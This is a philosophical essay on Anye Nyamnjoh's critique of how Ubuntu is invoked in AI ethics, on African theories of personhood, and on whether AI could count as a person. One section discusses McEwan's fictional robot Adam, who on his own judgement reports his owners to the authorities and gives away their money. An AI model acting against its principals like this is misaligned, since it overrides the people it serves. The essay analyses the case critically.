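# Anye Nyamnjoh on Ubuntu, personhood and the moral status of AI

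## Nyamnjoh's work and the Ubuntu idea of a person

Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh is a political theorist at the University of Cape Town who studies what African thought can offer the ethics of new technologies, including artificial intelligence. He is a senior research officer at the EthicsLab, a group in the university's Department of Medicine that approaches new health technologies from the African humanities. According to his EthicsLab staff page, *Dr Anye Nyamnjoh*, he holds a PhD in Politics and International Studies and coordinates the lab's research development programme of webinars, retreats and residencies. Before turning to technology, he worked on intellectual decolonisation. In *Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh's thoughts at the end of his Cambridge PhD*, he describes coming to Cambridge from Cameroon by way of a master's degree in Cape Town, and says he intends to continue that work.

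The Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds health research, pays for the programme. In his University of Cape Town profile, *Dr Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh*, he writes that he wants African scholarship to inform both the concepts people deliberate with, "like personhood, justice, and moral responsibility", and the boundaries of what counts as ethics. In 2025 he applied that interest to AI in a talk and an essay on how scholars use Ubuntu, a southern African ethical tradition. The main theories of personhood in this field, though, come from other philosophers, above all Ifeanyi Menkiti, Kwame Gyekye and Thaddeus Metz.

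### A person through other persons

The word "ubuntu" literally means "humanness", as Metz (2019) explains in *The African Ethic of Ubuntu*. Ubuntu is a human excellence, and someone who has it lives a genuinely human way of life. Most writers explain the idea with the proverb *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, "a person is a person through other persons".

In English that can sound like the truism that children need parents and adults need a society. Metz (2011), in *An African Theory of Moral Status*, warns against this reading. He argues that in typical African usage, the second "person" in the sentence is a term of moral praise. It means someone of good character, and one can be more or less of a person in this sense. So the proverb makes the controversial claim that people become good human beings entirely by relating to others in the right way. Plato and Aristotle would have disagreed, since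 they thought a well-ordered mind or the contemplation of the universe also contributed to a life well lived.

Scholars dispute how to define Ubuntu, and the proverb is a recent addition to the definitions. Gade (2013), in a doctoral thesis on Ubuntu and restorative justice, traced the word through written sources from 1846 onwards. Before 1950, authors always seem to have used it for a human quality. Some later called it a philosophy, an ethic, a worldview or a form of African humanism, and only in the 1990s did anyone use the proverb to say what ubuntu is, though the proverb itself may be much older. Leading authors still define it differently. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hunhu/Ubuntu in the Traditional Thought of Southern Africa* credits Mogobe Ramose with defining it as humaneness, while Stanlake and Tommie Marie Samkange link it with humanism and Desmond Tutu treats it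 as a philosophy of conflict resolution.

Quoting the proverb doesn't settle whom it covers. In *What is Ubuntu?*, Gade (2012) sorted the answers to that question he had found among South Africans of African descent. All the answers relied on the concept of a person, but people disagreed about who is one. Some counted all *Homo sapiens*, while others counted only black people, only those whom a community has incorporated, or only those who behave acceptably.

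### Two questions in one word

Part of the trouble is that people use "personhood" to answer two different questions. In *African personhood and applied ethics* (2020), Molefe follows the philosopher Kevin Behrens in separating a patient-centred sense of the word from an agent-centred one.

The patient-centred question is whether a being has moral status, which means we owe it moral consideration for its own sake. Metz tests for moral status by asking whether we can wrong the being. I may have a duty not to destroy a football, but I owe that duty to its owner, because nobody can wrong a ball. The agent-centred question is whether a human being has become morally mature in character and conduct.

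The answers can differ. A cruel and selfish adult has done badly as an agent, but anyone who tortures her still wrongs her. In *Personhood*, Jecker and Atuire (2025) find the same divide among African accounts, some of which stress excellence of character and others innate moral qualities. They propose a combined view they call Emergent Personhood.

### Menkiti and Gyekye

Most of this literature responds to an essay by the Nigerian philosopher Menkiti, first published in 1979, on person and community in traditional African thought. Menkiti starts from the theologian John Mbiti's formula "I am because we are" and concludes that the community defines someone as a person, rather than any "isolated static quality of rationality, will, or memory". At birth, a child is only a biological human being, and must go through rites of incorporation, such as initiation at puberty, and learn the community's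 rules. Personhood then grows as he or she carries out the obligations that come with a place in the community, so it is an achievement, and people can fail at it. Without incorporation, individuals are "mere danglers", a phrase Horsthemke (2018) quotes in *African Communalism, Persons, and the Case of Non-Human Animals*.

Anthony Oyowe has since written a book reconstructing this view. *What We Talk About When We Talk About Personhood* (Blog of the APA, 2024) summarises it as holding that a person must be biologically human, have "moral function" (moral personality, deliberative rationality and freedom), and undergo social incorporation. The reviewer complains, fairly, that Oyowe is vague about incorporation, the step everything else depends on. It seems to require that the individual live up to social obligations and that the community have customs and rites for granting personhood.

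Menkiti offers two pieces of evidence that children are not yet persons. Speakers of English and many other languages can call a baby "it", and African communities traditionally mourn a dead child less elaborately than a dead elder. The Ghanaian philosopher Gyekye (2002), in *Person and community in African thought*, rejects both. Akan, a Ghanaian language, has a single pronoun for all living things, so by Menkiti's reasoning the oldest man in the village would not be a person either. Gyekye attributes the restrained mourning for children to beliefs about the mother, such as the belief that too much grief will make her infertile. Also, not all elders receive grand funerals.

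Gyekye's main objection concerns failure. People strive to marry, to raise children and to achieve something through their own efforts, and some of them fail. Gyekye argues that they lose social status but no personhood, because a human being is a person "whatever his/her age or social status". Rationality, a capacity for virtue and a capacity for choice belong to people by nature, and the community "discovers and nurtures" these traits but doesn't create them. People can also step back from their community's values and reject some of them, which would be hard to explain if the community had entirely made them persons. Gyekye accepts that community partly constitutes a person, and calls his position moderate communitarianism, in contrast to what he regards as Menkiti's radical kind. Both are forms of Afro-communitarianism.

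Some of this disagreement is about words. Gyekye reports that Akan speakers say of a cruel or selfish man that "he is not a person", and praise a good one as a real person, which is very close to what Menkiti describes. Gyekye treats this as a moral judgement of someone who is a person all along, so he answers the patient-centred question while Menkiti mostly answers the agent-centred one. Menkiti contributed to the confusion. Metz points out that when Menkiti contrasts African thought with Western theories of reason, will and memory, he shifts from virtue to moral status, because Western philosophers offer those traits as grounds for moral status.

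Philosophers still disagree about whether people who can never take on obligations count as persons. Horsthemke objects that Menkiti's account seems to exclude people with severe cognitive disabilities, although it includes remembered ancestors. He also questions how communitarian Gyekye's alternative is. I think he is right to, because if people have the essential attributes of a person by nature, the community is mainly where a person develops.

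### Metz: the capacity for communal relationship

Metz tries to build a theory of moral status from the same tradition without excluding anyone who obviously has it. He rejects the view that only members of a community have moral status, because hermits and prisoners in solitary confinement plainly matter for their own sakes. He instead asks what relationships a being *could* have, regardless of the ones it actually has.

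The relationship he has in mind has two parts. People identify with each other when they think of themselves as a "we" and coordinate their behaviour towards shared ends. They show solidarity when they help each other for the other's sake and feel good or bad as the other's life goes well or badly. Together these are roughly what English speakers call friendship, or love in a broad sense.

A being can take part in the relationship as a subject or an object. A *subject* identifies with others and cares for them. Normal human beings could include an *object* in a "we", share its goals, sympathise with it, and benefit or harm it, even if it cannot respond. A being that can be both subject and object has full moral status, and one that can only be an object has partial moral status. A rock has no moral status because nothing can make its life better or worse.

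"Capable" means able in principle, without a change in the being's nature. A man who is asleep or drunk is still capable of caring for others, and so is one who chooses not to. Likewise, other people's fear or disgust doesn't disqualify a being as an object. Differences in degree of capacity also matter, but only when they are large. Chimpanzees and gorillas may be subjects to some extent, so Metz ranks them highest among animals. He places most other warm-blooded animals next and fish further down, and gives plants no moral status.

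Metz accepts that, on this theory, extreme psychopaths and people with severe mental incapacities lack full moral status, because they cannot be subjects. He still places them above animals, because human beings are far more able to sympathise with them and care for them. He counts this middle position in the theory's favour, though I expect many readers will find it the hardest part to accept.

The most persistent criticism of Metz is that he makes the moral status of other beings depend on their relation to humans. In *How to Ground Animal Rights on African Values* (2017), he replies to Horsthemke's charge that the theory is anthropocentric and speciesist. His earlier article already gives part of an answer. On his theory, being human is not itself the ground of moral status, so which beings have the capacity is an empirical question. I think this answers the charge of speciesism better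 than the charge of anthropocentrism. If a being's moral status depends on how readily humans can befriend it, then what we owe it depends partly on human psychology. Metz recognizes this difficulty in a footnote, where he asks whether cuter animals would have a higher moral status than ugly ones, but he leaves the question open.

### The case of a newborn

For Menkiti, a day-old baby is human but not yet a person, because no rite has incorporated her into the community and she has no obligations to carry out. It is less clear what others owe her in the meantime. Horsthemke takes Menkiti to exclude infants from personhood because they lack moral personality, and perhaps from moral status as well. *Moral force and the "it-it" in Menkiti's normative conception of personhood* defends a kinder reading, on which the "it" of childhood has some depersonalised moral standing.

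For Metz, a baby has partial moral status from the start, whatever she has achieved. She cannot yet be a subject of communal relationship, since she can't think of herself as part of a "we" or act for anyone's sake. But she is an object of it, because she cries, looks people in the eye and wants things, and adults can readily care for her. Metz gives no weight to her potential. If potential counted, an early foetus would have moral status too, but he holds that early abortion is permissible and infanticide wrong. Gyekye does count potential. He argues that children are persons because they will grow into moral agents, as a colt never will.

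As she grows up, she reaches full moral status on Metz's theory once she can care about others, whether or not she does. Menkiti would call her a person only as she took up her responsibilities. If she became a selfish and cruel adult, he could say she had failed at personhood, while Metz would say she still had full moral status so long as she remained capable of caring.

### Incompleteness

The EthicsLab also works with the concept of incompleteness, which its members take from Francis Nyamnjoh, a different scholar from Anye Nyamnjoh. According to the University of Cape Town's *Francis Nyamnjoh*, he joined the university in 2009 as professor of social anthropology. Incompleteness is roughly the idea that nobody is ever finished or self-sufficient, and its companion concept, conviviality, means living with others with this in mind. Gyekye quotes a similar Akan maxim, that a person is not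 a palm tree, to be complete in himself. In its statement of purpose, the EthicsLab cites Francis Nyamnjoh's *Incompleteness, Mobility and Conviviality* (2024) and applies the idea to ethics itself, which its members treat as "a constant work in progress", with concepts that people adapt to time and place.

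## What Nyamnjoh argues about Ubuntu and AI

In his 2025 essay and seminar abstract on Ubuntu and AI, Nyamnjoh asks whether invoking Ubuntu changes the analysis or only gives familiar conclusions "a warmer cultural tone". Anyone who quotes the proverb to show that a chatbot is or isn't a person has to answer the same question. Nyamnjoh himself takes no position on whether an AI could be a person.

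### The pattern he criticises

In *Beyond a buzzword*, a July 2025 essay on the blog Afrika Techno Policy, Nyamnjoh describes a pattern he keeps finding in work on Ubuntu and AI. An author starts with a problem, such as bias, loss of privacy or the exclusion of African voices from global debates. The author then introduces Ubuntu as a counterpoint to Western individualism and credits it with promoting care, solidarity, harmony and shared responsibility. At that point "the discussion often stalls", because the author hasn't shown what anyone should decide differently.

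Nyamnjoh doesn't dispute the problems these authors start from, and he calls the values "ethically rich". He objects that these authors rarely explain how Ubuntu changes our understanding of unequal power over data, which institutions it would call for, or how an Ubuntu response to the political economy of AI would differ from one based on fairness, responsibility or sustainability. This last difference is the hardest to show. If a biased hiring system is already wrong on grounds of fairness, condemning it on grounds of Ubuntu adds a second reason for the same verdict. That reason may persuade people who didn't care about fairness, but it doesn't change the analysis.

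Nyamnjoh doesn't name any of the work he has in mind, so it is hard to judge how common the pattern is, but examples are easy to find. *AI inclusivity and the centrality of Africa*, a systematic review, attributes the interest in Ubuntu to its emphasis on "relationality, communal well-being, mutual responsibility, and social interconnectedness". It reports that scholars find valuable insights in Ubuntu for deploying AI, then moves on to African participation in international regulation. *The Ubuntu Way*, which is about AI in health research, goes further, deriving a duty to promote the welfare of research participants and the interests of their community. But it also acknowledges that this resembles research ethics based on Western philosophy.

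De Vries (2024), the director of the EthicsLab, had made a similar complaint a year earlier in *Centering Africa as context and driver for Global Health Ethics*, writing that applying Ubuntu to ethics has come to look "almost formulaic". She blames an old habit of treating Africa as a place with only one theory worth mentioning. Writers who use the term Ubuntu disagree even about whether non-human organisms or objects have moral status, so an author who reports "the" Ubuntu view of a machine leaves out this disagreement.

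Nyamnjoh ends with questions for anyone who invokes Ubuntu:

- Does it reframe the ethical stakes?
- Does it propose other forms of reasoning, obligation or governance?
- Does it push back against the authority of the dominant paradigms?
- Or does it only signal pluralism and "Africanness", and leave the ethics of AI governance as it was?

These questions work as a loose test, since Nyamnjoh doesn't say whether one good answer is enough or who decides when readers disagree. A rough way to apply it is to remove Ubuntu from a paper and see whether any of the recommendations change.

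### Data that exposes a relative

Nyamnjoh thinks some authors do better, and his fullest example concerns privacy and consent. In what he calls the liberal model, privacy is a person's right to control access to their data, and consent is a transaction that makes collecting it legitimate. He objects that people cannot fully exercise rights over data individually, because data about one person affects others, knowledge comes from combining many people's records, and the uses of data often deepen existing inequalities.

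Genetic data illustrates his point, although this example is not his. Suppose a woman reads and understands a consent form, signs it, and gives a saliva sample to a company that is training an AI model to predict disease. The company finds that she has a harmful variant of the BRCA1 gene, which greatly raises her risk of breast and ovarian cancer. If the variant came from one of her parents, her brother has about a one in two chance of carrying it too, and if he does, he could pass it on to his children. The company has therefore learned something about him without his consent.

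On the liberal model as Nyamnjoh describes it, nothing has gone wrong, because the data was hers, she controlled access to it, and she agreed. The company took no data from her brother, so he can't object on that ground.

A relational analysis starts from the fact that the sample is about other people as well as her. The model learns little from one woman and needs patterns across thousands of people, so those people jointly produce what it learns. If the company sells the model's predictions to insurers, the families least able to afford higher premiums will suffer most.

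Nyamnjoh describes the alternative as treating privacy as "relational integrity", which depends on collective responsibility and oversight instead of "isolated permissions". In this example, the company would need more than a signature. It might have to answer to a panel, elected by donors and their relatives, that could forbid sales to insurers and decide how relatives learn about their risks. He also mentions proposals for a data commons grounded in Ubuntu, in which people govern data cooperatively as a shared resource rather than a commodity.

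A defender of individual rights could reply that the brother should have his own right to consent. That might work for one brother, but each sample also reveals something about parents, children and cousins, and a little about everyone with the same ancestry. Nobody could build the database if all these people had a veto, but without any vetoes the woman's signature would again decide everything. So some collective procedure has to settle what the company may do, and individual consent cannot supply one. Ordinary legislation could settle part of this, for example by barring insurers from using genetic data, and many liberals would support that.

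Nyamnjoh extends the argument to data colonialism, critics' term for the extraction of data from poorer countries in ways that recall colonial rule. Suppose the company collects its samples in Cape Town, with a signed consent form from every donor, and sends the data abroad to build a product it will sell elsewhere. Nyamnjoh argues that treating each person's data in isolation makes this extraction look legitimate. If the data reveals something about a whole population, thousands of individual signatures don't amount to that population's permission. He also thinks we have responsibilities to the communities most harmed by extractive infrastructure and to the future generations who will inherit the inequality.

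This changes who has a complaint, what would count as permission, and who should control the data. But Ubuntu may not be needed to reach these conclusions. Nyamnjoh credits relational frameworks "like but not limited to Ubuntu", and names feminist ethics as another. A feminist who had never heard of Ubuntu could object to the company's consent form on the same grounds.

He also doesn't say what should happen when the people concerned disagree. The woman may want to join the study while her brother wants her to stay out. An appeal to mutual recognition doesn't settle which of them should give way. If the family decides together, whoever has the most authority at home may make the decision, and that may not be her. *The Ubuntu Way* describes a common African reading of autonomy on which we respect a person because she is part of a community. That gives researchers a reason not to exploit her,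 but it doesn't obviously protect her from her relatives.

### Gender and environmental harm

Nyamnjoh's other examples come from work by Mensah and van Wynsberghe (2025), who write about Ubuntu and "sustainable AI", the study of AI's environmental and social harms. He praises them for criticising Ubuntu as well as using it. By his account, they use African feminist ethics to show how patriarchal interpretations of Ubuntu can perpetuate the marginalisation of women. They argue that mainstream debates about sustainability ignore African women, who are disproportionately harmed. For example, AI supply chains depend on mines and electronic waste sites, which often displace or harm women who farm and care for others in rural communities.

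A general appeal to harmony could easily miss this. A village may look harmonious because the women who lost their fields have no way to complain. Nyamnjoh says that Mensah and van Wynsberghe turn Ubuntu into a framework for examining power between men and women and obligations in a particular place. They ask for accountability and repair as well as fairness and transparency. An inspector who followed them would measure the mine's emissions, but would also ask who used to farm the land and what the mine owes those people.

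Criticism of Ubuntu is older than the debate about AI. De Vries reports that female African theorists have warned that its emphasis on communitarianism helps preserve a conservative patriarchy, which silences other voices. This makes it harder to say how much of the credit belongs to Ubuntu, since the correction comes from feminist ethics. Nyamnjoh thinks Ubuntu must evolve, and a tradition can evolve by taking in criticism from its own members. But anyone who cites Ubuntu in AI ethics needs to say which version they mean.

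AI ethicists usually describe environmental harm in terms of carbon emissions, energy use or resource depletion. According to Nyamnjoh, Mensah and van Wynsberghe also treat it as a breach in a spiritual and relational order. In their view, nature is a living entity in a chain that includes ancestors, deities and future generations, so caring for it is a moral and spiritual duty.

Mensah and van Wynsberghe apply the same thinking to "ethical dumping", the practice of putting data extraction and digital waste sites in Africa because the regulations there are weak. They see it as a violation of solidarity between regions, peoples and generations, whereas the usual diagnosis is a lack of consent or of compliance with the rules. On the Ubuntu view, a company that obeys every local law still wrongs the people who live beside the waste.

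Nyamnjoh finds this reframing deep and forceful, but says it "remains light on procedural detail". By his own test, it reframes the stakes but offers little on governance, because it doesn't explain how the values would change governance structures or policy tools. Someone planning a waste site would still not know whom to consult, who may speak for ancestors or for people not yet born, how much repair is enough, or who has the power to refuse.

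He doesn't raise another difficulty, which is that a company director who doesn't believe in a spiritual order has no reason to accept a duty that rests on one. A government with citizens of many faiths also can't easily write such a duty into law. The argument from solidarity only requires us to accept that people who profit from a technology owe something to those who live with its waste, so it is probably the better basis for policy.

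### Tokenism and power

In October 2025 Nyamnjoh raised this complaint in a talk to a philosophy seminar at Stellenbosch University, under a title that ended "from cultural representation to political resistance". In the abstract, *Ubuntu in AI Ethics*, he writes that debates about AI ethics often reduce Africa's contributions to "a singular invocation of Ubuntu". He accepts that invoking Ubuntu may give African thought some legitimacy in the field, but argues that doing so uncritically risks tokenism, meaning that an African idea is included as a sign of representation while the same people keep making the decisions.

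He had raised a related worry about global health ethics in a commentary with Ewuoso, *What type of inclusion does epistemic injustice require?* They warned that inclusion can itself produce exclusion, and that "intellectual confinement" may be one of its harms. This could easily happen in AI ethics, for example if a conference invites an African philosopher to explain Ubuntu and asks other people about everything else.

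In place of tokenism, Nyamnjoh wants to use Ubuntu to "shift power", examine systemic inequities, and build an African-centred relational ethics that engages with AI's "worldmaking power". Nyamnjoh (2025) explains this last phrase in *Shaping the future of technology ethics from Africa*, an article on the EthicsLab's programme. He writes that technologies help compose the moral, political and social worlds that people already live in, sometimes reinforcing hierarchies and sometimes unsettling them. We should therefore ask which forms of life a technology makes desirable or just. In the case of the saliva sample, we would ask both whether the woman consented and whether we want to live in a world where companies trade in families' medical futures.

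The abstract doesn't specify who should lose power, who should gain it, or how. The best clue is the data commons from his essay, which would move control of a dataset from the firm that collected it to the people the data describes.

There is also some tension in his proposal, because he associates Ubuntu with communal harmony and resistance disturbs harmony. People in power have often called for harmony when they wanted people to keep quiet. Metz's theory offers one way to resolve this tension. If solidarity means acting for other people's good, a firm that enriches itself at a community's expense has already broken the relationship, so opposing the firm doesn't violate Ubuntu. Nyamnjoh doesn't say whether he would accept this solution, but others have argued along similar lines. De Vries names Molefe and the feminist theorist Abena Busia among those who see relational thought as a reason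 to look closely at power and domination.

### Yilma's objection

Kinfe Yilma, of the University of Leeds, argues in *Ethics of AI in Africa* (2025) that Ubuntu does not offer a "clear, coherent and practicable framework" for AI ethics. He thinks the usual lists of its values, such as solidarity, harmony, hospitality and consensus, are too generic, and he sees little evidence that solidarity or consensus is distinctively African. Official documents do little to clarify the concept. In a 2021 resolution on AI, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights listed Ubuntu and a "communitarian ethos" as separate values, although Ubuntu is itself communitarian.

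He argues that even if we agreed on the values, we wouldn't know how to apply them. A software developer can't work out what to build from the idea that a person is a person through others. Engineers can design technology around values only if they know what those values require. Yilma adds that philosophers who have applied Ubuntu to social robots mostly assume that it is clear enough to use and that the whole continent shares it.

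He disputes that second assumption too, and thinks Ubuntu's influence is uncertain even in southern Africa. South Africa's interim constitution mentioned it, but the current one doesn't. Yilma also examined the five national AI strategies that African governments had published in English (Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda). Only Benin's reflects anything like Ubuntu, and it doesn't use the word.

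Yilma's policy survey is the weaker part of his case. He concludes that, apart from Benin's, none of the national or continental initiatives refers to Ubuntu or implies it. Yet he himself quotes the African Union's 2024 strategy, which calls for future ethics guidelines to respect "values such as Ubuntu". He is right that the strategy doesn't explain this. Governments can also leave out an idea for reasons unrelated to its quality. Yilma points out that ministries in charge of digital affairs led much of the drafting, and that Ghana's strategy relied heavily on a continental blueprint with almost nothing on ethics. Effoduh (2026) argues in *Decolonizing the governance of artificial intelligence in Africa* that African AI frameworks reproduce colonial hierarchies by importing outside models with little adaptation. If that is right, the absence of Ubuntu is better evidence of how officials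 write strategies than of whether Ubuntu could guide them.

Nyamnjoh's examples don't depend on Ubuntu being pan-African. The argument about the saliva sample would be just as good if only a few philosophers in Johannesburg had ever held it. *Beyond the Algorithm*, on AI in clinical decisions, uses Ubuntu modestly, as a "philosophical resource" rather than a description of what Africans "really believe".

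The objection about application is much harder to answer. The consent case partly answers it by identifying a rule that would change (one person's signature would no longer be enough) and an institution that could replace it. This guides regulators more than developers, but Yilma asks about governance as well as design. The feminist argument also gives some guidance, because an assessor can use it to decide whose losses to look for. The environmental argument gives very little, and Nyamnjoh himself makes Yilma's point when he complains that it lacks procedures.

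Yilma and Nyamnjoh reach different conclusions, but both think that authors praise Ubuntu without working out what it requires. Yilma wants scholars and policymakers to define African AI ethics first, including the principles of Ubuntu and how they apply. Nyamnjoh wants authors to apply Ubuntu to particular problems and judge it by what changes. His approach seems more promising, because people seldom agree on a definition in the abstract, and a hard case at least shows them what they disagree about. But someone has to finish one of the cases. A charter for a single genetic data commons, stating who belongs to it, who can refuse, and what happens when a member's brother objects, would meet Yilma's demand better than another list of values.

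## Whether an AI could be a person by relational criteria

Nyamnjoh leaves open whether an AI could be a person, and other philosophers who work with African ideas disagree about it. Some argue that a machine could be a person under an account of personhood built on relationships, perhaps even if it feels nothing. Their critics reply that a machine can only imitate the relationships these accounts describe.

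### Wareham's argument

Christopher Wareham, a philosopher at Utrecht University, deliberately chose an African account of personhood that seems to exclude machines and argued that even this account could count them as persons. Wareham (2023), *Artificial Intelligence and African Conceptions of Personhood*, reprints the argument, which he first published in 2021. It concerns personhood in the patient-centred sense, a high moral status that he calls minimal personhood. He calls the agent-centred kind maximal personhood. In a story Wareham retells, President Kenneth Kaunda of Zambia confused his guests by saying that Margaret Thatcher was "truly a person", which he meant as high praise.

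Some African accounts make membership of the human species both necessary and sufficient for minimal personhood, which rules out machines. Wareham finds this criterion arbitrary. It also can't explain why saving a baby born without a brain would be worse than letting it die if saving it caused a healthy person to die, since both are equally human.

He turns instead to Metz's theory, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

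1. A being is a person if it can be both a subject and an object of communal relationship with ordinary humans.
2. An AI might one day behave just like something that cares about people and thinks of itself and them as a "we".
3. We should then presume that it really can be a subject.
4. Humans could identify with such an AI and sympathise with it, so it could be an object too.
5. We should therefore recognise it as a person.

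The reference to ordinary humans makes Metz's theory human-centred in practice. A dolphin gains no moral status from getting on well with other dolphins. Wareham accepts this, but points out that an AI must be able to relate to ordinary humans and doesn't have to be human itself. Whether people could relate to a machine in this way is then an empirical question, and he thinks they could. Viewers pity the robot in the film *Chappie*, and people already treat real robots as companions. It doesn't matter that the affection goes only one way, because Metz also gives a high moral status to people with severe dementia who cannot return it.

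Tearful cinema audiences show only that we sympathise with characters whom a film presents as having feelings. On Metz's theory, people must also be able to benefit or harm an object of communal relationship. Wareham can rely on such examples because he has already supposed that his AI is a subject with emotions of its own, so his argument wouldn't extend to a machine that people love but that has no emotions.

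So the argument depends mostly on the presumption that an AI which seems to care really does. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block deny that a computer understands anything by manipulating symbols, and on their view its sympathy would be a simulation. Wareham replies that future AIs may be partly organic, so the objection might not apply to them. He also compares the harm of granting too much moral status with the harm of granting too little. The ancient Egyptians gave cats an extremely high moral status, which did far less harm than denying equal status to women and enslaved people. Finally, he cites Mark Bedau's claim that an unthinking device could pass for human in conversation only by storing more pieces of information than there are particles in the universe.

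Language models have weakened this last reply. They converse fluently with an ordinary amount of memory, and many people who use them doubt that they feel anything. So a machine doesn't need an impossibly large memory to sound caring and, for all we know, it doesn't need to care. The comparison of mistakes is a better argument, but it holds only if other things are equal, and recognising something as a person creates serious obligations. For example, if a company's chatbots were persons, we would need a very good reason to switch any of them off.

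If Wareham is right, researchers who might create an AI with these capacities should explain how they would protect it from fear and exclusion. He adds that welcoming such beings may be a condition of our own personhood in the maximal sense. He doesn't claim that such an AI exists or ever could, or that Metz's account is the only African one or better than Western ones. He also leaves legal personhood aside.

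### Klara and Adam

In *The Moral Standing of Social Robots* (2022), Nancy Jecker, Caesar Atuire and Martin Ajei go further, because they don't require the machine to feel anything. They work from two novels.

In Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, a family buys Klara, an "artificial friend", for Josie, a seriously ill girl. Klara becomes a loyal friend to Josie and grows close to her mother. The shop that sold Klara also sells a more advanced model, but the shop's manager could never feel towards those robots as she did towards Klara's generation.

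Adam, in Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me*, is sentient and brilliant at moral reasoning. He belongs to Charlie, whose girlfriend Miranda once lied under oath to convict a man of rape. The man had raped her closest friend, who later killed herself. Adam reports Miranda to the authorities and donates the large sums he has earned for the couple. Miranda goes to prison, their plan to adopt a small boy fails, and Charlie smashes Adam's head with a hammer.

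Jecker and her co-authors judge that Klara is a person and Adam is not. On their account, a person is anything that can commune with others and shows pro-social virtues such as loyalty and generosity. Intelligence matters only insofar as it serves these ends, and sentience might enhance personhood but isn't essential. By contrast, they say, utilitarians would count Adam as a person because he can suffer, and Kantians would because he can reason morally. Ubuntu changes the conclusion here, which is what Nyamnjoh asks of people who invoke it.

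Adam still has some moral standing, unlike a mere object such as a robotic vacuum cleaner. The authors think Charlie was wrong to attack him, although they would let humans deactivate a dangerous robot.

This account joins the two senses of personhood that Wareham keeps apart. He wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had proposed that a being must be morally excellent to have the moral entitlements of a person. Jecker and colleagues come close to this by making moral status depend partly on how well an individual actually relates to others. An unwelcome consequence is that selfish or solitary people would have lower moral status. In a later book, which they summarise in *Authors meet critics*, Jecker and Atuire (2025) avoid this by holding that all humans are moral equals. They still allow an AI without conscious states to become a person through close, pro-social relationships with humans.

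### The choice between a robot and a human

Jecker, Atuire and Ajei say that even if Klara is a person, someone who could save only Klara or Josie should save Josie rather than toss a coin, and that a robot should make the same choice. They then imagine Klara-Q+, who relates to Josie better than any human could, and still put humans first when other things are equal. They would save the robot if the human were someone like Hitler, because other things would not then be equal.

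They find a similar preference among American soldiers in Iraq, who used robots called PackBots to defuse bombs. The soldiers awarded medals to damaged robots and held funerals for them, but readily sent robots on missions that might have killed a human.

Jecker and her co-authors place the robot's moral standing below the human's, but their criterion does not seem to support this ranking. If moral status depends on how well a being relates to humans, Klara-Q+ should rank above Josie. Partiality could explain choosing Josie, but not giving her a higher moral status. A father who saves his own child instead of a stranger's needn't think the stranger's child has a lower moral status.

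### Gordon's objections

The philosopher John-Stewart Gordon objected to the account soon after it appeared. In *The African Relational Account of Social Robots* (2022), he is inclined to think that such robots would be entitled to moral and legal personhood, though perhaps only in the distant future, so he disputes the grounds for personhood more than its possibility. Jecker, Atuire and Ajei set out his objections and answer them in *Two Steps Forward* (2022).

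Gordon first argues that a machine's intelligence can't be confined to social purposes, because the machine applies it to everything it does. They accept this description but don't see how it counts against their view. A chess computer may be highly intelligent, but nobody concludes from this that it is a person. Their reply seems right, since a general ability can matter morally because of only one of its uses.

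Gordon's objection about the meaning of "pro-social" is more serious. He thinks Adam acted well "from an impersonal moral standpoint", because lying is wrong, and that the family suffered because they failed to understand this. He says that an Ubuntu framework that excludes Adam is "deeply wrong". Jecker and her co-authors answer that Miranda lied out of loyalty to her friend and to stop a rapist from attacking someone else, whereas Adam deliberately harmed his family without first discussing with them whether what they had done was right. They overstate Miranda's case by saying that the man had killed her friend, since their own earlier article says the friend died by suicide.

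The authors also need to say which community counts. Adam betrayed his household, but courts depend on honest witnesses, and the people who received the money presumably benefited. Elsewhere the authors deny that a robot could be a person if it helped its human friends commit terrible crimes, so loyalty to one's own circle can't be enough. But if the wider community counts too, Adam has a stronger claim to personhood than they allow. They report that Charlie and Miranda later missed him and agreed that he had cared for them in his own way, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that he couldn't form close ties with anyone.

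In his last objection, Gordon asks why a robot should take priority over a human who commits genocide but not over one who kills fewer people. He also asks whether the authors would judge African warlords as harshly as Hitler. They say they would, and name Charles Taylor and Joseph Kony. They explain that a highly pro-social robot is a person and a perpetrator of genocide is not, so the number of victims isn't the only consideration. But this explanation seems to apply to anyone who fails at personhood, including people who have killed nobody.

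Gordon also says that choosing the human in a tie is speciesist. They reply that we prefer humans because *we* are human, which connects us to other humans in morally significant ways, and that visiting aliens would lack this reason. But Klara would lack it too. She might save Josie because Josie is her friend, but this reply gives her no reason to save a human stranger before a robot she loves. The authors had seen this problem in their first article, where they refused to justify putting humans first by saying that humans are the same kind of being, since robots could then favour other robots.

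### The case against artificial persons

Rennie Naidoo, a professor of information systems at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, thinks this line of argument misunderstands persons. Naidoo (2026), in *Ubuntu, generative AI and machine-mediated relationships in South Africa*, argues that chatbots simulate social life without sharing in it. Ubuntu calls for mutual recognition, shared vulnerability and accountability, and it comes out of a particular social history. Engineers can design software that helps a community live by these values, but he denies that the software itself could bear Ubuntu.

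Nyamnjoh writes in an article for general readers, *Could AI Create a New Form of Inequality in South Africa?* (2026), that a chatbot may answer a lonely student warmly but cannot be vulnerable in return, forgive or be forgiven, or be changed by the encounter. People disappoint each other, apologise and try again, and he thinks these difficulties are part of what gives relationships their moral meaning. He also fears a "relational apartheid", in which richer people get human attention and poorer people get machines.

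Some of these points concern today's products more than machines in general. A company could build a chatbot with a permanent memory that nobody could reset, and its conversations would then change it in at least one sense. Naidoo leaves some room for this in the Stuff version of the article, where he says that "current AI systems" cannot live these values as people do. His worry about inequality doesn't depend on whether chatbots could be persons. Even if they were, a patient who wanted a human nurse and got a chatbot would have reason to complain.

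In *Rethinking Remote Work, Automated Technologies, Meaningful Work and the Future of Work*, Edmund Terem Ugar (2023), a philosopher at the University of Johannesburg, asks whether a robot could be a colleague to someone whose human colleagues have all gone. Colleagues show solidarity by covering for each other. He argues that a robot could cover for a sick worker, but she could never return the favour because the robot has no interests. Nor could it properly appreciate her work, since it has no subjective experience of the stress and joy involved. He concludes that befriending a robot wouldn't help her become more of a person either. Friedman (2022), in *Ethical concerns with replacing human relations with humanoid robots*, similarly connects becoming "fully human" with relationships that involve reciprocity and solidarity.

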